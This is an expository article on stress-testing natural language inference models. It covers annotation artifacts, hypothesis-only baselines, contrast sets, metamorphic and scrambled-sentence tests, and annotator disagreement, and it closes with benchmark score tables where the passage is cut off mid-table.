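# Stress tests of natural language inference models: rewording and restructuring sentences to detect shortcut reasoning

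## Natural language inference and the shortcuts its benchmarks allow

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Most datasets use three labels. A pair is an entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, a contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the hypothesis could be true or false given the premise. For example, given the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment, and "There are two women in the living room" is a contradiction. "The women are sisters" would be neutral, since hikers may or may not be related. The entailment in this example does not hold in reverse, since two women outdoors need not be hiking.

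Researchers took up NLI as a test of language understanding because much of understanding a sentence is knowing what follows from it and what conflicts with it. But a system can often find the right label from surface features, such as a "not" in the hypothesis or many words shared by the two sentences. A rule based on such features is called a shortcut if it gives the right label on most benchmark items but is not valid inference. A stress test is a set of items that researchers build or alter, for instance by rewording or restructuring sentences, so that a particular shortcut causes errors.

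By the usual definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. In the hiking example, two women could be hiking while two other women sit in a living room, so the pair is a contradiction only because readers assume that both sentences describe the same two women at the same moment. Readers' assumptions sometimes differ, so Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared language models with the spread of 100 human labels per item.

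### The benchmarks and the systems

The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges began in 2005, and the first three are called RTE 1, 2 and 3. Their datasets are small and use two labels, entailment and not entailment. The RTE development set in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks, has 277 pairs.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) was much larger than earlier datasets. Its premises are photo captions from Flickr30k. Crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) read a caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*). These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. MultiNLI (2018, often shortened to MNLI) also has hypotheses written by crowdworkers, but its premises come from ten genres,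 including letters and fiction. The test sets contain about 10,000 pairs for SNLI and 20,000 for MultiNLI, according to *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026).

Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020) came out of dissatisfaction with these two. Over three rounds, its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, with Wikipedia passages as premises in the first two. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues treat round three as the hardest.

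Researchers have run two kinds of system on these benchmarks. A fine-tuned classifier, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is pre-trained on ordinary text and then trained on labelled inference pairs to output one of the labels. A prompted language model receives the two sentences with an instruction, without training on labelled pairs, and the experimenter reads its answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ended their prompt with "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." For the open models, they took whichever of the three words had the highest probability.

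A fine-tuned classifier can learn shortcuts from the habits of the workers who wrote its training hypotheses, because the same pool of workers wrote the test hypotheses under the same instructions. A prompted model is not trained this way, though its pre-training text may have included parts of the benchmark. Its score also depends more on how the prompt presents the task. Madaan and colleagues found that base models (models without instruction training) did rather badly on most of their benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten.

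### What the hypothesis gives away

SNLI hypothesis writers start from a caption describing people doing something and write one false hypothesis, one that might be true, and one that is true. The quickest way to write the false one is to deny the activity or say that everyone is asleep. For the one that might be true, writers can add a detail that the photo can't settle, such as a reason, a relationship or a mood. For the true one, they can replace specific words with general ones. Each hypothesis is a good example of its label, but the labels end up with different vocabularies.

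Proebsting and Poliak computed, for each word in the SNLI training hypotheses, the share of its occurrences that fall under each label. Contradictions contain 93% of the 592 occurrences of "nobody" and 84% of the 1,747 occurrences of "sleeping". Neutral hypotheses contain 94% of the occurrences of "vacation" and 85% of those of "tall", while entailments contain 95% of those of "Humans". Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts because they come from how people wrote the data, not from the meaning of the labels.

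A direct way to measure how much the artifacts help a classifier is to hide the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which gives about 33% accuracy when the three labels are equally common. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues each trained such hypothesis-only classifiers and found that they scored well above chance on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Negation was among the strongest signs of a contradiction.

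Later re-runs show how large the effect is. On SNLI, Proebsting and Poliak got 64% from a simple word-count classifier (Naive Bayes) and 72% from a fine-tuned BERT that saw only hypotheses. The BERT score is more than halfway from guessing to a perfect score. On MultiNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 54.3% from a logistic regression over single words and word pairs, in line with the 2018 result. The same method scored 42.0–43.1% on the ANLI rounds, so the adversarial procedure removed most of these cues but not all of them. On RTE, which has two labels, it scored 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

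These numbers describe the datasets. They show that a model could label many SNLI examples correctly without reading the premise, but they don't show that a model given both sentences ignores one of them. They are also a lower bound on the shortcuts available, because a hypothesis-only classifier cannot use cues that depend on both sentences. One such cue is lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that NLI models rely heavily on it.

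### Inference data written by language models

If the problem came from tired crowdworkers, language models might write more varied hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak tested this by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, for a portion of the same captions. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with only 77% of its labels in a sample.

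The artifacts were much worse in the model-written sets, where hypothesis-only BERT classifiers reached 86–96%, against 72% on SNLI. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words passed 60% on each model-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label. The artifacts are worse because the model-written hypotheses repeat the same phrases. GPT-4, for example, used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in the training hypotheses it wrote, as an all-purpose way of contradicting a caption. Its labels were still about as accurate as SNLI's. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs per dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so checking that each item is correct does not protect a dataset from artifacts.

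The models' habits may also resemble the workers'. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's set, higher than on SNLI itself. The models in this study date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered.

Chomphooyod and colleagues took precautions against shortcuts when they built SEA-NLI, a set of 2,160 items about Southeast Asian culture that GPT-5.2 wrote and native speakers reviewed. In the prompt, they forbade the known cues. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not rest on a simple "not", neutral hypotheses could not hedge with "might" or "possibly", and entailments could not repeat too much of the premise. They then ran a word-count classifier and DeBERTa-v3 (a strong fine-tuned classifier) on the items, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite those that either one got right.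 Only 2.07% of the candidates passed the first round. These make up the normal set, and rewritten items that passed later form the hard set.

To test whether word overlap still predicted the label, they scored a rule based only on the overlap between premise and hypothesis, which assigns entailment if overlap is high, contradiction if it is middling and neutral if it is low. They used weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, weighted by label frequency.

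| Rule | Unfiltered | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56.95% | 54.09% | 39.66% |
| Hypothesis length | 51.02% | 39.02% | 54.04% |

The overlap rule loses most of its predictive power on the hard set, but less than three points on the normal set, which went through the same prompt rules and both filters. A similar rule based on length (longest for entailment, shortest for neutral) is *more* accurate on the hard set than on the unfiltered data. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the hard set's surplus of entailments. Whatever the reason, weakening one cue does not guarantee that the others stay weak.

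They also report that two Gemma-based models scored only 21–29% when prompted with the hypothesis alone, and conclude that the set is robust against simple artifacts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prompted model that has never seen the dataset has had no chance to learn its patterns. The 2018 experiments were informative because their classifiers were trained on the data. A comparable test would train a hypothesis-only classifier on part of SEA-NLI.

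On the English items themselves, GPT-5.4 scored 89.11% on the normal set and 77.51% on the hard set, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.72% and 74.88%. The hard items require more local knowledge, and the set was built from items that a strong classifier got wrong, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of shortcuts alone.

### How current models score

The most recent scores on the older benchmarks come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who queried their hosted models in November 2026. The scores are percentage accuracies on unaltered items. Every system except RoBERTa is a prompted language model.

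| System | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI (mean of three rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

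The rows are not strictly comparable. The hosted models (the last four) were tested on a sample of MultiNLI, and Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, was tested on just 400 items per task. The ANLI figure for RoBERTa comes from a larger version trained on more data. All the language models were tested with a single prompt per task, and some of the low MultiNLI scores reflect a bias toward one answer word more than a failure to understand the sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make this point about Muse Glimmer. The list has no Claude model, and OpenAI's entry is from 2024.

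Even so, MultiNLI clearly no longer separates the strongest systems. A RoBERTa classifier, a 2019 design, scores within two points of the best language model. Other fine-tuned classifiers do better still. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), T5 and DeBERTa scored about 92% and 91%, more than ten points above a prompted Gemma 2 9B. On ANLI, the same systems' scores span more than 26 points.

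Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test on SNLI. In an older result from *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025), six small prompted models scored between 61.5% and 87.4% on balanced SNLI samples.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that the best base models scored 80–90% on some benchmarks but no higher than 70% on ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7 have since scored above 70%, although the 2024 figure is for round three alone. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found that every one left some room for interpretation. Part of the missing ten per cent or so on MultiNLI is therefore probably unattainable.

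Do the current models get these scores by way of the artifacts? Talman and Chatzikyriakidis approached the question with new items that no model could have memorised. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. After human checking, 168 items of the former kind and 148 of the latter remained. They then deleted all the nouns and computed how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

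R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

All eight language models kept more on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the deletion instead left only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested, with 42–59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. This is hard to explain unless the models were relying on the small words that carry the artifacts.

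This result is good evidence that language models can fall back on the cues when little else is left, but not that they need them. With the sentences intact, the same models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right. The new items are easy and few, and most had a single volunteer annotator, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But a model that relied wholly on the known cues could not have scored that high. Neither result shows whether a model uses the cue or the inference on an ordinary benchmark item, where both lead to the same label. Testing that requires intact, readable sentences on which the cue and the inference lead to different labels.

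## Designing a test: the suspected shortcut, the rewrite and the expected answer

A model reads the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and correctly labels the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" an entailment. It may have identified who paid whom, or it may have relied only on word overlap, since every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

Designing a test that tells the two apart takes five steps:

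1. Write the suspected shortcut down as a rule that a person could apply by hand. "The model relies on word overlap" is too vague to test. "Answer entailment if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and not entailment otherwise" will do.
2. Work out what the rule predicts, starting with the benchmark itself, since a classifier has little reason to learn a rule that fails on its training data. This one works well. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, reproduce a count by McCoy and colleagues for MultiNLI, in which 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs with full overlap (89%) are entailments.
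3. Choose a rewrite on which the rule and a correct reader give different answers.
4. Fix the expected label before any model sees the item.
5. Ask people who don't know the expected label to judge the rewritten items, and drop or relabel those where they disagree with it.

### The judge and the actor

In the table below, the hypothesis is always "The actor paid the judge" and only the premise changes.

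| Version | Premise | Overlap rule | Correct reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The judge was paid by the actor. | entailment | entailment |
| Reworded | The judge received a payment from the actor. | not entailment | entailment |
| Role-swapped | The actor was paid by the judge. | entailment | not entailment |
| Scrambled | The was by judge actor paid the. | entailment | no answer warranted |

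The reworded premise is a label-preserving rewrite, meaning that the correct label stays the same. The overlap rule gives a different answer only because the word "paid" is gone. If a model changes its answer, it has responded to a change that doesn't affect the inference, but the test doesn't show why. The model may follow the overlap rule, or it may not connect "received a payment" with "paid". A model may also keep its answer either because it understood both sentences or because it answers "entailment" to everything.

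The role-swapped premise is a label-changing rewrite, meaning a small edit that changes the correct label. It has exactly the same words as the original, so the overlap rule still predicts entailment, and a model that also predicts entailment has missed who paid whom. A model that always gives the same answer can't pass both this item and the original. However, a model could still pass both by using another cue that the edit introduces. If the researcher had made the hypothesis false by adding "not", a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would have chosen the right label because of that word.

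The expected label for the role-swapped item is "not entailment" because readers may differ on how the two sentences relate. If both describe the same payment, they conflict. If there could have been two payments, the premise leaves the hypothesis open. The overlap rule predicts entailment, which is wrong in either case.

No label is correct for the scrambled premise, because the word order no longer shows who paid. A model that confidently answers "entailment" must be using information that survives the scrambling, such as which words are present, though it may still use word order when the sentence is intact. If a model abstains, that shows only that it can detect a scrambled sentence, not that it can distinguish the judge's role from the actor's.

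No single one of these tests can identify the rule behind a model's answers. Here is how four imaginary models with different weaknesses would do:

| What the model does | Original | Reworded | Role-swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the overlap rule | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always answers "entailment" | right | right | wrong |
| Answers "entailment" if actor and judge come in the same order in both sentences | wrong | wrong | wrong |
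| Gets the roles right but doesn't connect "payment" with "paid" | right | wrong | right |

A researcher who ran only role-swapped items would see the same error from three of these models and could easily report that all three rely on word overlap. The columns together distinguish the four models, but they don't distinguish every possible shortcut. For example, a looser overlap rule that requires only four of five words to match gives the same answers as a model that always answers "entailment". Separating those two requires a premise that shares few words with the hypothesis. A model can also get any one item wrong by accident, so a real test needs many items built on the same plan.

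Even a clear failure is evidence about only one trained model. As Schlegel and colleagues point out, a test without its own training examples shows what a model learned from the data it had. It doesn't show whether the same kind of network could learn better.

### Checklists, contrast sets and metamorphic tests

Software testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language models with a method called CheckList. The user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or telling the doer of an action from its object, and whose columns are types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple items with known labels, often generated from templates. Invariance tests change the input in ways that should leave the answer the same. Directional expectation tests change it in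 ways that should move the answer in a stated direction. For example, if someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, a sentiment model should not rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

One pair of their tests resembles the example of the judge and the actor. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, both about 91% accurate on their benchmark, had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are duplicates, but BERT got 65.8% of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa 98.6%. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are not duplicates, and on pairs like these BERT's error rate was 97.4% and RoBERTa's was 100%.

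Word overlap alone can't explain the second result. Both kinds of pair share the same number of words, so a rule based only on overlap would have to answer both alike, and its two error rates would add up to 100%. BERT's add up to 163% and RoBERTa's to 199%. The order of the names doesn't explain RoBERTa's errors either. The pairs that the models wrongly called duplicates have the names in the same order, but RoBERTa also failed every item of the type "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", where the order differs. It isn't clear what rule, if any, RoBERTa was following, though either test alone would have suggested a much simpler explanation.

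Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, concentrated on label-changing rewrites. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test item, most of which change its label. They reasoned that benchmarks have gaps, such as the scarcity of SNLI entailments with the word "sleeping", and that a model that uses a shortcut scores well until someone writes the missing items. Nobody can fill every gap, but an expert can make small edits to an existing item that keep the surface cues and change the answer.

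Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to write its contrast set by hand, because a program that could reliably change an item's correct label would usually have to be able to do the task already. The creators should also work without looking at a model's answers, or the set would reflect that model's quirks. In this respect contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one. The work is feasible, since for most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for a thousand edits.

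Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets, each containing an original test item and edited versions of it, for ten datasets, none of them an NLI benchmark. In NLVR2, a model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. A strong model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the edits. Its family consistency, the share of sets in which it got the original and every edit right, was only 30.1%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% and family consistency was 77.8%, so the effect varies a lot between tasks. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets and did only slightly worse on the edits, which makes it unlikely that the edits were just harder.

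A contrast set can reveal that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but passing one can't confirm that the line is right, since nobody can write out every possible edit. "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" notes this limit and adds that it also applies to ordinary test sets.

CheckList's invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, a technique for software whose correct output nobody can easily look up. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, write the requirement as

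R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

where the x's are inputs, f is the model, R_in is the relation between the inputs and R_out the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For a label-preserving rewrite, R_in means that x₂ rewrites x₁ without changing its label, and R_out means that f(x₁) = f(x₂). In one of their examples, the premises are "All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird" and the conclusion is "Tweety can fly". The rewrite replaces the first sentence with "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." The two versions are logically equivalent, so a model that accepts the conclusion in only one of them has made a mistake, and the tester can tell this without knowing which answer is correct.

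Metamorphic tests therefore save labelling work, because they can use unlabelled sentences. Zhou and colleagues also expect them to suffer less from memorised benchmarks, since a model that remembers the answer to the original won't necessarily give the same answer to the rewrite. The drawback is that a model can pass while being consistently wrong, as when it answers "neutral" to everything and so passes every label-preserving test. Label-changing rewrites catch this model because the answer to the judge and actor item should change when the roles do, whatever the right answer to the original is. Tests should still use gold labels where they exist.

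### What scrambled sentences can show

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested NLI models on scrambled sentences. For 98.7% of MultiNLI examples, it found at least one random word order for which the model still gave the gold label. That condition is easy to meet, since a model guessing at random among three labels would meet it for about 98% of the examples after only ten word orders each. It is more telling that the models mostly kept the answer they had given to the intact example. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a model came close to the best scores of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI even with the words in both sentences shuffled.

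*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) introduces nine transformations meant to destroy a text's meaning, and reports that the best models of the day still answered, partly because a three-label classifier cannot decline. Its closest option is "neutral", but that label should mean that the reader understood both sentences and found that the first does not settle whether the second is true. A tester can instead check the model's confidence or train the model to reject broken input, which the paper reports is fairly simple. When prompting a language model, the tester can offer "cannot tell" as a fourth answer.

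Current language models may also be able to unscramble the text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes experiments with written-out reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the experimenters shuffled all the words of the reasoning, models could still extract the answer 62–90% of the time, compared with less than 3% when they replaced the words with random ones. Extracting an answer from a text is easier than judging an inference, so this result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it makes a right answer on a scrambled item weak evidence for a shortcut.

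Testers can make unscrambling harder by separating words that were neighbours. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled versions of expressions that they could explain well in their normal order. The models restored the expressions 18.4% of the time when no neighbouring parts had stayed together, and 40.2% when two neighbouring pairs had. In the scrambled premise in the table above, no two words that were neighbours in the original are still adjacent, in either order. But the premise has only seven words and one obvious story, so a model that guesses well may still be able to restore it.

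### When a rewrite changes the label unnoticed

Label-preserving tests work only if the rewrite leaves the label unchanged, which is easy to get wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model correctly accepted the conclusion "I own a car" from the premise "My car has four wheels". When they replaced "car" in the premise with "vehicle", the model changed its answer to "unknown". This was also correct, because a vehicle with four wheels could be a quad bike. But a tool that swaps words for related ones might well make the same change and record it as a paraphrase, and an invariance test would then count the model's new answer as an error.

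The replacement failed because the more general word made the premise weaker, and a weaker premise supports fewer conclusions. The same replacement in the hypothesis would have preserved the label in this item, because someone who owns a car also owns a vehicle. In other items it can change the label from neutral to entailment, since "I own a truck" leaves "I own a car" open but entails "I own a vehicle". Negation reverses the direction, so "I have no vehicle" is a stronger premise than "I have no car". No word pair is safe in general, because whether a replacement preserves the label depends on the sentence it is in, the words around it and the hypothesis.

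Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by applying laws of logic to a formal version of the premises and translating the result back into English. The translation can still introduce errors, so they check a sample of the items. Rewrites made directly in ordinary language lack the guarantee that the laws of logic provide, so people have to read the items.

### When readers disagree about the label

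People who read the items may disagree. To find out whether such disagreement is just carelessness, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took about 500 pairs from five datasets and showed each to 50 people. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

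If the differences were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. So for each pair they fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one centre, but 20% of pairs had a second group of ratings with more than a fifth of the weight, and these extra groups tended to reappear in the held-back ratings. In one such case, people disagreed on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. In a follow-up experiment, ratings varied more when people saw a whole paragraph than when they saw one sentence, though longer texts are also more tiring to rate.

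In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the three labels and collected 100 votes per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers SNLI and MultiNLI development items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the original gold label for 24.97% of the 1,514 SNLI items and 31.77% of the 1,599 MultiNLI items. One premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

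Changes on this scale are about what we should expect from five votes. If 60% of people favour one label and 40% another, the majority of five randomly chosen people will back the less popular label 32% of the time. Majorities of 100 votes also vary. When Nie and colleagues had a new group of 100 annotators label a sample of 200 MultiNLI items from the set, the two groups' majorities matched on only 86%. The set contains only contested items, and nobody relabelled the rest of the development sets. The changed labels make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the full MultiNLI one.

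A stress test is less reliable if it starts from an item whose label people dispute. ChaosNLI includes a MultiNLI item that splits people 56 to 44, and a model that gives the minority answer is marked wrong even though that answer is reasonable. Rewording such an item can also shift readers from one interpretation to the other, so a change in the model's answer may reflect a real change in how people read the sentence. It is safer to start from items with high agreement and to collect new votes for the rewritten versions, since people may agree less about the rewrite than about the original.

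A test made only of items that annotators agree on leaves out much of the material on which models differ from the gold label. The classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested were about 90% accurate on the items with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Leaving out the disputed items seems acceptable when looking for a shortcut, because the tester needs to be sure that an apparent error is a real one. But the test would then be a poor way to estimate how well a model does on inference in general.

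### A disputed case: "caused the car to stop"

A test from September 2026 shows how much can depend on the expected label. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something odder, such as jumping in front of it. Linguists explain this by the M-heuristic, a general principle that listeners infer an unusual situation when a speaker chooses an unusual phrasing over an available simple one. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu) tests whether NLI models draw this inference.

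The test has 188 pairs, nearly all built on 15 verbs such as "melt", "break" and "open". The premise is either simple ("The chef melted the butter") or roundabout ("The chef caused the butter to melt"). The hypothesis says that the chef did this either in a normal, direct way or in an unusual or indirect way. Under the principle, simple phrasing matches the normal way and roundabout phrasing matches the unusual one. The gold label is entailment if the phrasing and manner match and contradiction if they don't, and no pair is labeled neutral.

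Three classifiers fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored far below the 33% expected from random guessing, with DeBERTa and BART at 0% and RoBERTa at 2.7%. Scores this low suggest that a model is consistently applying a different standard from the test's. DeBERTa answered "neutral" every time, BART 97.8% of the time and RoBERTa 89.4%.

Under a strict reading of the task, "neutral" is clearly right, since both phrasings are true however Larry stopped the car. "Larry caused the car to stop by pressing the brake" is strange but not contradictory. The classifiers' training data were also unlikely to teach them a different answer. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes MultiNLI as modelled on SNLI, where a neutral hypothesis was one that might be true. That label best fits an inference that a speaker can take back in the next clause.

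The gold labels are easier to defend under the looser definition of entailment, which covers whatever a typical reader would take to be most likely true. Researchers have disagreed since the first RTE challenge about whether this definition includes what a speaker only suggests. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues wanted the task to separate such suggestions from entailment proper, while Manning wanted models to draw the inferences people draw in practice. Large datasets have mostly followed Manning. On his view, whether the sentence entails the manner depends on how strongly people infer it from the phrasing.

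Butnaru and colleagues cite experiments by Phillip Wolff that allow a rough estimate of how reliably phrasing indicates the type of cause. For direct causes, people chose the simple phrasing about 58% of the time and the roundabout one 38%. For indirect causes, they chose the simple phrasing about 5% of the time and the roundabout one 85%. The NLI test requires the reverse inference, from the phrasing to the cause. If direct and indirect causes are equally common, the probability that a simple phrasing describes a direct cause is 58/(58 + 5), or 92%. The probability that a roundabout phrasing describes an indirect cause is 85/(85 + 38), or 69%. If direct causes are four times as common, which seems closer to everyday life, the probability for the roundabout phrasing drops to 36%.

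Given these numbers, the gold labels are arguable for the simple premises and hard to defend for the roundabout ones. People use the roundabout phrasing for 38% of direct causes, so it can't contradict the hypothesis that the cause was direct. "Neutral" is therefore a defensible answer for every item, and probably the best one for half of them.

Butnaru and colleagues concede that their labels come from theory rather than annotators, and that the models may be behaving properly for a semantic task. They still think the problem extends to how the models represent sentences, because DeBERTa's internal representations of the roundabout sentences were closer to those of descriptions of direct causes in 29 of 30 comparisons. But all the similarities were around 0.999, so the differences were very small.

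They also prompted Gemini Flash-Lite, which scored 0% with a plain NLI instruction, 21.8% when asked to reason about what a speaker would typically imply, and 100% when given an explanation of the M-heuristic with the Larry example. The last prompt contained the principle that had generated the gold labels, so the 100% score mainly shows that the model can apply the tester's standard once the prompt states it.

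Human votes on the 188 pairs would settle most of this. A directional test could also avoid the argument over labels, because it would not require the answer "entailment". It would compare the probability that a model gives to "in an unusual or indirect way" after each of the two premises, and the model would pass if the probability was higher after "caused the car to stop". A model that is sensitive to the phrasing could pass even if it answered "neutral" every time.

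## Adding irrelevant text, spelling errors and format changes

Disagreements over the expected label, like the one about Larry and his car, are less likely when a rewrite doesn't change the inference. Testers can make such rewrites by adding a phrase that carries no information, misspelling a word, or putting the same two sentences into a different prompt. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built large test sets of the first two kinds and introduced the term "stress test" to the task. The term comes from engineering, where it means pushing a system beyond its normal load to find its weak points.

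### The 2018 stress tests

Naik and colleagues began by reading 100 errors made by Nie and Bansal's classifier, then the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI, and sorting them by likely cause. (A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and compares the two lists.) Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors. In these, the model answered "entailment" for unrelated sentences that shared many words, or "neutral" for entailments that shared few. In another 13%, a word such as "no" or "not" seemed to trigger "contradiction". Missing world knowledge explained 12%, antonyms 5%, numbers 4%, and long premises and bad grammar 3% each. In 6% the right answer was unclear even to people, and 26% had no visible cause.

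These percentages suggest shortcuts to test for, but they don't show how much the model relies on them, because the analysis covers only errors. Many of the items that the model got right may also contain "not" or have a premise and hypothesis that share many words.

For three of the categories, they added a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation. Here are their additions, applied to the judge and the actor:

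| Test | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | 5 of 5 |
| Word overlap | (unchanged) | The actor paid the judge **and true is true**. | 5 of 9 |
| Negation | (unchanged) | The actor paid the judge **and false is not true**. | 5 of 10 |
| Length mismatch | The judge was paid by the actor **and true is true** (added five times) | (unchanged) | 5 of 5 |

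The additions preserve the label because, if T is a tautology, "p and T" is true in exactly the situations where p is true. So if p entails h, "p and T" also entails h, and p entails "h and T". Contradictory and neutral pairs keep their labels for the same reason.

The expected labels are logically correct, but people might still find the sentences too strange to judge, so Naik and colleagues had three annotators label a sample. Their labels matched the expected ones for 91% of the word overlap items and 85% of the length items, about as often as people agree on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The paper has no such figure for the negation set, which was the hardest of the three for most models.

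For the spelling test, a program picked one word of the hypothesis and either swapped two adjacent letters ("teh" for "the") or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. This usually preserves the label, although a swap can produce a different word, such as when "trail" becomes "trial".

The remaining two sets contain new inferences. For the antonym set, a program took a sentence, such as "I love the Cinderella story", and replaced one word with its opposite to make the hypothesis, "I hate the Cinderella story". Every pair is labelled "contradiction", so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86% of a sample of the pairs.

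The premises of the number set come from algebra problems. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds, so that pair is an entailment. Reversing the pair makes it neutral, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. To make contradictions, the program changed the number or put "less than" or "more than" in front of the correct one. Annotators found 98% of a sample trivial. But generating pairs this simply can leave clues to the label, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, reached more than 80% accuracy on this set with three hand-written rules.

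### Scores then and since

The table shows percentage accuracies for two of the 2018 encoders, one by Nie and Bansal and one by Chen and colleagues, and for three later classifiers. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested the three later classifiers on the same sets.

| Model | Unaltered MultiNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling | Antonyms | Numbers |
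|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 64.6 | 56.8 |
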